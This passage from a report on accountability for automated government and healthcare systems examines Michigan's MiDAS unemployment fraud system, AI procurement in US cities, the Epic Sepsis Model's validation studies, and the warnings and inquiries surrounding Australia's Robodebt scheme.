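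A team under Susan Easton drafted the agency's forms. Easton revised each draft and sent it to the legal department, which passed it to Stephen Geskey, the head of policy and procedures. The agency's director gave final approval. Easton could not recall whether anyone had discussed if the forms gave people a fair chance to respond. Geskey testified that he had not personally reviewed whether certain forms were legally sufficient, and he did not review the legality of averaging wages either. With a legal department involved, each person could easily assume that someone else had settled these questions.

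CSG recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh. But it also proposed clearer questionnaires and having an examiner review each decision the software recommended. The agency adopted the averaging but not the clearer questionnaires or the examiner's review. CSG's chief executive later said that the state had decided whether the system complied with the law.

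FAST said it had built what the agency told it to build, and an agency witness agreed that the agency alone controlled the decision rules. However, FAST's contract required it to develop templates for the notices that met federal and state rules on delivery, so the agency and FAST could each blame the other.

The staff who collected the money assumed the debts were valid. Debra Singleton, who ran the collection unit, had no role in deciding who had committed fraud and no power to stop collection. When people called her unit to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. Another unit prepared files so that the state could oppose the cancellation of fraud debts in bankruptcy. Its manager had no training in assessing fraud and did not know that software was making the decisions. This was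 an ordinary form of structural secrecy, in which the agency's own rules kept complaints from the employees who spoke to the accused, and those employees could not reopen a case.

Geskey testified that he had recommended against the decision rules for fraud because he wanted the findings to rest on substantial evidence, and that the agency ignored him. The court could not tell whether he had warned Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, or her predecessor. His account needs some caution because he was a defendant who stood to benefit from having objected, and he later drafted the agency's defence of automatic decisions.

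Moffet-Massey took over when the system was almost fully in place. She received updates every week or two, and testified that apart from a "hiccup here or there" it did what the agency expected. She had the automatic fraud decisions switched off after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, a federal official warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make such decisions. She replied that her staff had searched the relevant manuals and found no such limit.

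Appeal results were a clearer warning. FOX 17 reports that a February 2016 audit found judges had upheld only 8% of the agency's fraud findings that reached them, and had reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the rest. The backlog of all unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so managers could not use the 8% figure to work out the error rate for all fraud findings. But an agency that loses most of its contested fraud cases should examine the uncontested ones. By Thompson's standard of negligent ignorance, managers who could see the appeal results had a duty to ask what was going wrong, even if none of them had designed the rules.

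### What the courts decided

In 2017 Michigan settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection and review the fraud findings. Legislators later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies identified by a computer.

A separate case established that the victims could seek money from the state. Grant Bauserman had protested on time when the agency demanded $19,910 from him in December 2014, but it took his tax refund the following June. In September it declared its findings void, and it later returned the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could sue the state for damages if it had taken their property without due process. Three months later the state agreed to a $20 million settlement, which a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan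 Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

About 3,000 people shared the settlement, an average of less than $7,000 each before legal fees. It covered only people who had to pay, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to present their side. Most of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused received nothing from it, although some had received refunds through the earlier review.

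The courts have treated the individual officials more leniently. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that Geskey and Moffet-Massey were immune from the remaining claims. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional. The four plaintiffs still in the case had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money, and no earlier ruling had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful. Officials who use a new kind of system can benefit from this need for a clear earlier ruling, because there may be no similar case.

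The claims against CSG and FAST went further. In 2021 the District Court held that a jury could find that both companies had helped cause the harm. It said that being one of several contributors is not a defence and that following the state's instructions did not excuse FAST. This is close to Thompson's view that a person is still responsible when others are also involved. The court was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, so it did not find either company liable. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists the case as ongoing.

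### How US cities buy AI now

Michigan bought MiDAS through a formal request for proposals, with expert advisers and a detailed contract, but local governments acquire much of the AI they use today with far less scrutiny. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, mostly from technology or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. The researchers coded transcripts from 23 hours of interviews for common themes and compared them with the cities' purchasing handbooks and contract templates where they could get them. They recruited participants through personal introductions, which helped officials speak openly but weighted the sample towards large cities. They did not interview vendors or residents.

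Whether anyone reviews a purchase often depends on its price. In many cities, employees can use a government payment card to buy something below a set cost without anyone else's approval. One procurement director explained that these thresholds sort purchases by risk. That works reasonably well for office supplies, but a cheap AI tool can do as much harm as an expensive one. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent and could have exposed residents' information. The city's IT director said his department could see little of what other departments bought below the threshold. Another city centrally reviewed every vendor deal, including donations.

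Cities can also avoid competitive bidding by joining a contract that another government has already negotiated, usually without reopening its terms. Some accept donated software, as New Orleans did with predictive policing technology from the data company Palantir. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already uses, and hospitals can similarly get prediction tools from the supplier of their patient records system. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI outside the formal process. This is plausible, but 19 interviews without a count of purchases cannot establish how often it happens.

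Competitive bidding does not guarantee that anyone asks about harm. In one city, about ten employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. IT reviews typically covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. These checks are based on the assumption that software does what its programmers intended, so they rarely test whether an AI system is accurate enough for the job. In one purchase of a chatbot service, the city and the vendor never discussed the risk that the chatbot would give false answers.

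Even when employees asked the right questions, many had little power over vendors. Companies refused to say how accurate their systems were for different groups, or whether they would use the city's data for training. Cities had to sign contracts before they could try some systems, and several employees regretted the terms only after harm had appeared. One contract limited a city to five support calls. Another city had to invent its own measures to evaluate a gunshot detection system, because the vendor supplied no evaluation or guidance on conducting one.

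### Buying a system can set policy

The legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue that AI systems that governments buy effectively "make policy", as Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) recount in *Disclosure or Marketing?*. A vendor's design choices can determine how the government treats people, though buyers may see these choices as technical details. Mulligan and Bamberger consider greater transparency a necessary first step, so that officials can examine the choices and make sure they reflect public values.

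MiDAS supports the argument, with one complication. The rule that silence proves fraud changed what the state treated as fraud. If a legislator had proposed it in a bill, opponents could have challenged it in public before it took effect. Instead, it was one requirement in a long, technical request for proposals. The complication is that the agency, not a vendor, controlled MiDAS's decision rules, so a full disclosure by FAST would have told the agency little it did not already know. The people who needed the information, including legislators, lawyers for the unemployed and claimants, had no part in the purchase.

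### Reforms to public buying

The most widely shared reforms come from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023. Its fact sheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics such as training data, testing and intended use, and more than 300 public organisations use it. Kuehnert and colleagues analysed 39 completed sheets and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them, about half from vendors and half from public bodies.

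Most vendors explained reasonably clearly what their product was for, but few provided evidence that it worked. Of the 39 sheets, 21 contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" and did not describe the test data. Another, asked about performance, reported how much time its product saved in writing reports. Twenty-two sheets received the lowest possible score on training data.

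This is unsurprising because the coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising, and some worry about revealing too much to competitors. The coalition mainly checks whether a sheet is complete, so each government must judge whether the answers are accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues consider the sheets useful for starting a conversation with a vendor, but think governments also need direct testing or outside evaluation. Their study describes what vendors disclose, but it did not measure whether the sheets changed any purchase.

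The coalition also offers contract clauses that require vendors to plan for AI incidents, fix problems that arise and let governments monitor performance. These are more promising than a voluntary fact sheet because a city can enforce them. But most cities in the interview study used only parts of the coalition's templates. The clauses also have no effect when an employee accepts a vendor's standard terms online or the city joins an existing contract without renegotiating it.

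Federal rules have been less stable. In 2024 the Biden administration set requirements for how federal agencies use AI, but the Trump administration revoked them. The White House budget office issued replacement memoranda in April 2025. The one on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to use their contracts to protect government data and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. As federal rules, these memoranda would not have applied to Michigan's purchase of MiDAS.

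There is little evidence that any of these reforms changes what governments buy, and it is mostly anecdotal. The most encouraging example in Johnson and colleagues' study comes from a city that required purchases to pass an AI review. When a vendor told the city's IT director that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", she refused to buy the product. Reviewers in other cities asked similar questions but could not reject a purchase, and many systems went ahead although the vendors had not met the cities' standards.

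## A sepsis prediction tool used in hundreds of hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a tool for predicting a deadly condition, without having to make a new purchase. A review of new purchases, which lets a city refuse a product, would not have covered it.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* (2026). Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot recognize sepsis while it is developing.

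Epic Systems, which supplies patient record software to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. It used information in a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high enough score triggered an alert. Each hospital could choose the threshold for alerts (MedCity News, 2021). A lower threshold produces more alerts but may miss fewer patients.

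### How the model reached hospitals

As Jercich describes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic included the model in its record software and did not charge for it. A hospital that already used the software therefore had no new supplier to choose and no price to approve. Staff still had to set a threshold and decide who would receive the alerts, but these were settings in a system the hospital already had. A review triggered by price, like those in many US cities, would not have applied to a free feature.

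Hospitals also had reasons to want the tool. Federal agencies judge them partly on sepsis, and international guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises a 2021 investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, through an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017.

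Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another company's sepsis model or one of their own. That is fair, but hospitals would have had to buy or build another model, whereas they already had access to Epic's.

### What researchers found in Michigan

The best-known independent test came three years after the release. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. It compared the model's scores, using a threshold of 6, with which patients developed sepsis.

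Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It nevertheless produced alerts for 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Scaled down to 1,000 stays, the results were roughly as follows:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a test catches, here 22 out of 66, or 33%. Only 22 of the 181 alerts were correct, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

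Sensitivity depends on the threshold a hospital chooses. *Discrimination* measures more broadly how well a model gives higher scores to patients who develop sepsis than to those who do not. Researchers usually report it as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Each of the 66 stays with sepsis can be paired with each of the 934 without it, which gives 61,644 pairs. The AUC is the share of those pairs in which the stay with sepsis has the higher score, with ties counting as half.

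Tossing a coin would give an AUC of 0.5, or about 31,000 correct pairs. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet, which would be about 47,000 to 51,000. The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63, or about 39,000, which is halfway between the coin toss and the lower of Epic's figures.

An alert is most useful when clinicians have not yet acted. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. That is about five such patients per 1,000 hospital stays, or one per 38 alerts.

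### Why Epic's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation. Epic had used billing codes to identify past patients with sepsis, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also treated sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

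In effect, Epic had trained the model to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The Michigan team excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened, and it used a definition of sepsis closer to the one federal health agencies use.

Epic disputed the study. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under its own definition, but thought the definition was of little use to hospitals or patients. His criticism is convincing, because a warning that arrives after treatment has begun adds little. The error resembles the one in the care-allocation model that used spending as a stand-in for illness. In both cases, developers used an administrative record in place of the medical fact they cared about.

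Results varied widely outside Michigan Medicine, so a good result at one hospital was weak evidence that the model would work well at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first model produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

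### Whether the model injured patients

The Michigan study shows that the model performed poorly but does not establish that it injured anyone. The researchers compared the model's scores with diagnoses and did not test whether patients fared worse because their hospital used the model. Nurses and doctors could still recognise sepsis that the model had missed.

The model could still plausibly have harmed patients. Staff might take the absence of an alert as reassurance, or spend time on false alarms while another patient needs care. Either could delay treatment, and each additional hour before sepsis treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). But to show that the model caused such delays, researchers would have to compare similar patients treated with and without it.

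Epic maintains that the model saved lives. Its spokesperson told Becker's that sepsis deaths fell by 22% at Prisma Health and by 7% at Yale after the hospitals began using it. Those figures are some evidence for Epic's claim, but hospitals that introduce a sepsis alert often pay more attention to sepsis in other ways, which alone could reduce deaths.

### What each group could see

Epic's developers needed many past cases to train the model. Chart review by doctors is the most reliable way to identify sepsis, but it is slow, and billing codes were already in the records. Using the codes was reasonable for developers building a first version. Promoting the model with accuracy figures based on those codes is harder to defend, because researchers already knew that billing codes were a poor guide to who had sepsis. By Thompson's standard of negligent ignorance, Epic should have tested the model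 against a clinical definition before hundreds of hospitals used it.

The hospital managers who adopted the model saw a free tool for a leading cause of death, with respectable accuracy figures, from Epic, a supplier they already relied on. Testing it would have meant identifying sepsis in thousands of past stays, and many hospitals have few people who can do that. As more hospitals began using it, each could more easily assume that another had checked. Yet the managers had their own patients' records, which could provide information that Epic's figures could not.

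If about seven out of eight alerts are wrong, a busy nurse has good reason to stop rushing to respond, although the correct alert is then wasted too. STAT reports that doctors tuned out the alerts or hospitals turned them off. The burden of alerts could also rise suddenly, as it did at 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

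Clinicians can easily notice false alarms, but a missed case produces no alert, so they could use the model for years without learning that it missed two-thirds of cases. But employees of several major health systems told STAT in 2021 that the model routinely failed to identify sepsis in advance. Some hospitals reported that patients benefited after staff refined the model, but this took at least a year.

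At first, no group knew how well the tool predicted sepsis, because no one treated checking it as their job. A hospital could find out by comparing the tool's scores with patients' outcomes, as the Michigan researchers did.

### Responsibility that ends at handover

Interviews with AI developers help explain why a supplier might leave that job to its customers. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners from companies, universities and open-source projects. They readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that preventing it was someone else's job, often at another organisation.

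One engineer had assembled a machine translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for those components, and he thought the client who deployed the result was ultimately responsible for any bias. Another participant compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, whose customer turns the pipe into gun barrels. A third had worked closely with a customer to build a system on site, but could not find out what happened to it after the prototype.

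Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the others. Modularity makes large programs manageable, but engineers may come to feel responsible only for their own part. For example, a student building cancer detection software did not know how the X-ray machine had gathered his data, so he could not judge the data's limitations.

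The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through people they knew, so the interviews cannot show how common the attitude is. The researchers also did not study Epic. But the interviews do show that people can hold this view sincerely. Widder and Nafus thought the engineer with the translation demonstration was stating what he believed to be a fact, not making an excuse.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that lack of knowledge is also a problem. Several organisations may each control part of an AI system, but each can usually see only one or two steps along the supply chain, a limit they call the *accountability horizon*. A supplier may not know where customers will use its model, and a customer may not know how the supplier trained and tested it. Cobbe et al. conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough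 about both its development and its use to assess the risks reliably.

They were writing mainly about AI services that companies rent over the internet, where a supplier may have very many customers. The sepsis model only partly fits their argument. Epic dealt directly with hospitals and knew what they would use the model for, and the Michigan researchers could measure how well it worked without access to Epic's development process. The horizon was a bigger obstacle to repairing the model than to testing it, because Epic had fixed the weight that the first version gave each piece of information.

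### The revised model

In November 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a widely accepted clinical definition of sepsis and learns from each hospital's past patients. Epic also began recommending that hospitals complete this training before using the model in care, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. These changes addressed the main criticisms of the first version.

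In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of Epic's model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. It outperformed the first version at every site. When both versions were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

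Most alerts were still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected. All four health systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how it performs without tuning. The study was also not designed to measure effects on deaths.

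Ideally, the researchers would have run both versions without showing anyone the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for care. Showing them could have distorted the results, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, and the researchers counted those orders as part of the evidence that a patient had sepsis. The number of sepsis cases did not rise noticeably after the switch, which suggests that the distortion was small. Any test of a model in use can have this problem, which a hospital can avoid by testing the model before turning it on.

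Epic told the researchers that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the original, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have good reason, since the old version reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four systems, but a hospital has to check the tool's performance locally to know whether it works that well there.

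### How many hospitals test their tools

More hospitals now say they check their predictive models for accuracy. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey for the US government. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 80% used models from the supplier of their record software. The share that had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Another 11% had evaluated some or a few, and 15% did not know.

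These figures probably overstate somewhat how well hospitals check their tools. About half of those invited responded, usually through their chief information officer, and an "evaluation" could be much less thorough than the one in Michigan. A separate analysis of the 2023 survey found that hospitals that had built their own tools were more likely to test locally than those using their record supplier's, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals using tools built by someone else may therefore be the least likely to test them, even though they have the greatest need to.

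Hospitals' capacity for testing is also uneven. In a 2026 report by CCM and KLAS Research, 93% of health systems were using AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*). A hospital can test a model without one, but doing so routinely is harder.

In the government survey, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI said more than one body was accountable for evaluating it, and about a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check financial models. The comparison is reassuring only if each of a hospital's bodies also does its own check. Otherwise a committee can assume that a department head has tested the tool, much as officials at Michigan's unemployment agency could assume that someone else had reviewed the fraud notices.

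## Robodebt, where officials had been warned

Hospitals could use the sepsis model for years without learning how many patients it missed, but officials running Australia's Robodebt scheme had been warned. The scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients. Government lawyers had questioned its central calculation before it began, and others raised the same problem repeatedly over the next five years. These warnings make it hard to claim that nobody chose the harm.

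Robodebt was simple automation that compared two sets of income records using ordinary arithmetic. It used no machine learning, so it is a poor guide to how modern AI models fail, but it is useful because so much evidence survives about the people who ran it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 government documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Few inquiries into an automated system have established so precisely who received which warning and when.

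The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. In that time the federal government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment in which Beach (2026) approved compensation for the victims.

### How averaging produced false debts

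The benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual income figures. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. This method is called *income averaging*. Michigan's MiDAS did much the same with quarterly wages.

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year. She then leaves her job to study and receives a benefit of $600 in each of the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earned nothing. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200 in a fortnight. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have been overpaid in the 13 when she claimed:

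13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $200) = $5,200.

In fact she owes nothing. Errors like this do not cancel out over a large population, because people mostly claim benefits while earning little, and averaging moves income from their better months into the fortnights when they claim. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the Royal Commission, pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

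Before Robodebt, Human Services used averaging only as a last resort, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026). When tax records suggested that someone had under-reported their income, a compliance officer usually tried to contact the person and looked for information from third parties. The officer averaged the income if these steps did not produce enough information.

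Robodebt removed the officer's search. The department told people about the mismatch, asked them to show that they had not under-reported their income, and demanded repayment if they failed to do so. Some demands concerned income from as far back as 2010–11, so people could need payslips from a job they had left years earlier. Benefit recipients were in a similar position to Morton Thiokol's engineers, who lost the argument over *Challenger* once they had to prove that a launch was unsafe, but the recipients had far less evidence.

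The officers' searches had also limited how many debts the department could raise. The original proposal projected 866,857 reviews and savings of about $1 billion. By Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. Officers had used an approximation only for cases they could not resolve, but the department now applied it to anyone who did not answer adequately.

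### What officials knew before the scheme began

The Department of Human Services devised the scheme, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014, Social Services' in-house lawyers advised that averaging income might not be consistent with the legislation, which required the department to consider what people actually earned or received each fortnight. Policy staff added that the resulting debts might be wrong.

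On 12 February 2015, Human Services sent a briefing to Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, and to the Minister for Human Services. The briefing included Social Services' advice that the plan would need a change in the law. On 20 February, Morrison agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes.

A week later, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the revised plan would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he deliberately misled them, since he had always intended averaging to be central to the scheme. He also deleted the reference to averaging from the draft cabinet proposal and added a statement that the scheme would not change how income was assessed.

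A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015, along with 50 others from the same portfolio. The document did not mention averaging or any legal risk and stated that no new legislation was required.

By then the officials involved believed different things. The two whom Withnell had misled now understood that the scheme used averaging, but had come to accept that this was the old last resort, automated, and therefore lawful. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, still thought that Human Services had dropped averaging. Two of the Human Services officials who developed the scheme had believed from the start that the law did not need to change, and both inquiries accepted that they believed this honestly.

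The argument was still weak because it depended on the older practice being lawful, which the 2014 advice gave good reason to doubt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission attributes the mistake partly to "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that designed the scheme, whose staff did not properly involve their own department's lawyers. By Thompson's standard, this ignorance was negligent, because officials designing a way to calculate debts should find out how the law defines a debt.

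Production pressure made them less likely to ask. Morrison had promised in an interview to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the government expected the package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. The timetable was rushed, and Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary at Human Services, pressed her staff to meet it despite concerns that, in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's view, called for independent legal advice.

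### The warnings that followed

People who disputed their debts could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which ruled in many cases that income averaging could not establish a debt. Human Services did not appeal these rulings but kept averaging other people's incomes. The tribunal did not routinely publish its first-level social security decisions, so people who received debt notices had little chance of learning that others had already won.

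By early 2017 the press was reporting on families who had received debt notices at Christmas and on a young man's suicide, according to a Royal Commission passage quoted in LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The Commission also found that Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Tudge rejected that finding.

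Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. That month one of its lawyers, Mark Gladman, told a colleague that the arguments for averaging were "weak". He urged the department to get advice quickly from the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's legal service, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023).

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had also begun an inquiry. By this time Wilson knew that the scheme used averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first response to the inquiry. In the second response she knowingly gave misleading explanations, including the claim that the advice had concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and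 it resumed.

An official who joined either department later that year could reasonably conclude from the Ombudsman's report that an independent body had settled the legal question. Withnell's false assurance had a similar effect in 2015, when Wilson relied on it. In both cases, one person's deception gave other people a defensible reason to carry on. A series of decisions that seem reasonable given what each person knew can therefore include a dishonest one, and people who act later may have no way to tell.

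But the warnings continued, and some reached senior people directly. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* lists two from July 2017. A tax office director asked Human Services for an urgent assurance about how it was using tax data, and told the department to stop using the data until it gave that assurance. The barrister Peter Hanks then argued at a conference that averaging was unlawful, and a Human Services lawyer in the audience passed a summary to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department.

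In 2018 Social Services finally asked an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for an opinion. InQueensland's *If legal advice isn't what the government wants to hear* (2022) reports that the draft was described as potentially "catastrophic" for the scheme. The department took no steps to have it finalised.

In March 2019 the Australian Government Solicitor advised Human Services that the scheme was probably unlawful. Madeleine Masterton, a Melbourne woman, was then challenging a $40,000 debt in the Federal Court. The department dropped the debt, which avoided a ruling on averaging, and the scheme continued for months, according to InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). The scheme ended only after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

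The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned the scheme, or revised it drastically, at the start of 2017. According to the Australian Government's response to the Commission, Human Services carried out about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 under the programmes that followed, or 81% of the total. Not every review led to a debt, but most of the people affected came under review after the problem was widely known.

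### Not knowing and not wanting to know

The cabinet committee members who saw only the final proposal did not know that it relied on income averaging, and nothing in it prompted them to ask. Much of this was structural secrecy. Human Services understood how the scheme worked, Social Services had the legal advice, and the tribunal saw the disputed debts.

By contrast, the officials who left the Clayton Utz draft unfinished had a specific reason to doubt that the scheme was lawful and an easy way to settle the question. Leaving it open in those circumstances amounts to not wanting to know the answer. Such officials can truthfully say that they never received final advice that the scheme was illegal, but only because nobody completed it.

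Dropping Masterton's debt had a similar result, although government lawyers often settle cases for ordinary reasons. The handling of a 2017 review by the consultancy PwC also had that result. Human Services paid the full fee but never received the final report, which was nearly complete. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told PwC not to deliver it, to keep the Ombudsman from learning that the scheme was unlawful. Campbell denied this under oath. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Golightly had probably made the decision without Campbell. Golightly had died before either inquiry began, so she could not give her account.

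The PwC episode shows how hard it is to prove that someone avoided the truth on purpose, even with the documents, because a heavy workload can also leave a draft unfinished. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved an earlier settlement with the victims in 2021, held that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. He saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

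Murphy was writing before the Royal Commission made thousands of documents public. With that evidence available, the victims' lawyers added a claim of *misfeasance in public office*, which is a civil wrong rather than a crime. To succeed, they would have had to show that officials knew their conduct was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was, and that they knew it would cause harm or were recklessly indifferent to whether it would. Beach thought the claim was stronger for the years from 2017 than for 2015, which fits the record of warnings. The parties settled, so no court decided whether any official had committed misfeasance.

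### What followed for the officials

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter of its report. The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate, but reconsidered after its inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. In March 2026 it published its findings that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and that Morrison, Campbell and two other officials had not.

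It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because the admissions they made to its investigators cannot be used in a criminal trial. It accepted that Withnell might have come to believe that the scheme needed no new legislation, and it was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the cabinet committee. Separately, the Australian Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 of the 16 current and former officials it examined had breached the public service's code of conduct.

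The two main inquiries disagree most sharply about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled. He knew in February 2015 that the plan needed new legislation, but in March he put forward a proposal that said it did not, without asking why the position had changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected the view that he should have realised the document was misleading. It reasoned that departments often changed their positions as a proposal developed, that a final proposal carried the assurance of both department heads, and that Morrison, who is not a lawyer, had dozens of proposals to deal with.

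Morrison welcomed this conclusion in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) and blamed officials for giving ministers inaccurate advice. He added that he had left the portfolio before the scheme went into operation.

The inquiries also differ on what would have happened if he had asked. The Royal Commission thought Wilson would have told him that Human Services had given up averaging, and that he would have had reason to question this because he understood that the plan still used it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought officials would have told him they now understood why the scheme was lawful, and that he could have accepted this. The second answer is at least as likely, given what most of the officials believed by then. But it defends his honesty better than it defends his decision not to ask, because he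 could not have known the answer in advance.

Stuart Robert, who became the responsible minister in May 2019, also disputed the criticism of him. He denied dismissing his department head's advice that the scheme was illegal and said officials had not shown him the Australian Government Solicitor's advice when he took office. InDaily's *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal* (2023) reports that he told the Royal Commission he took legal advice to Morrison, by then prime minister, "within two hours" of receiving it.

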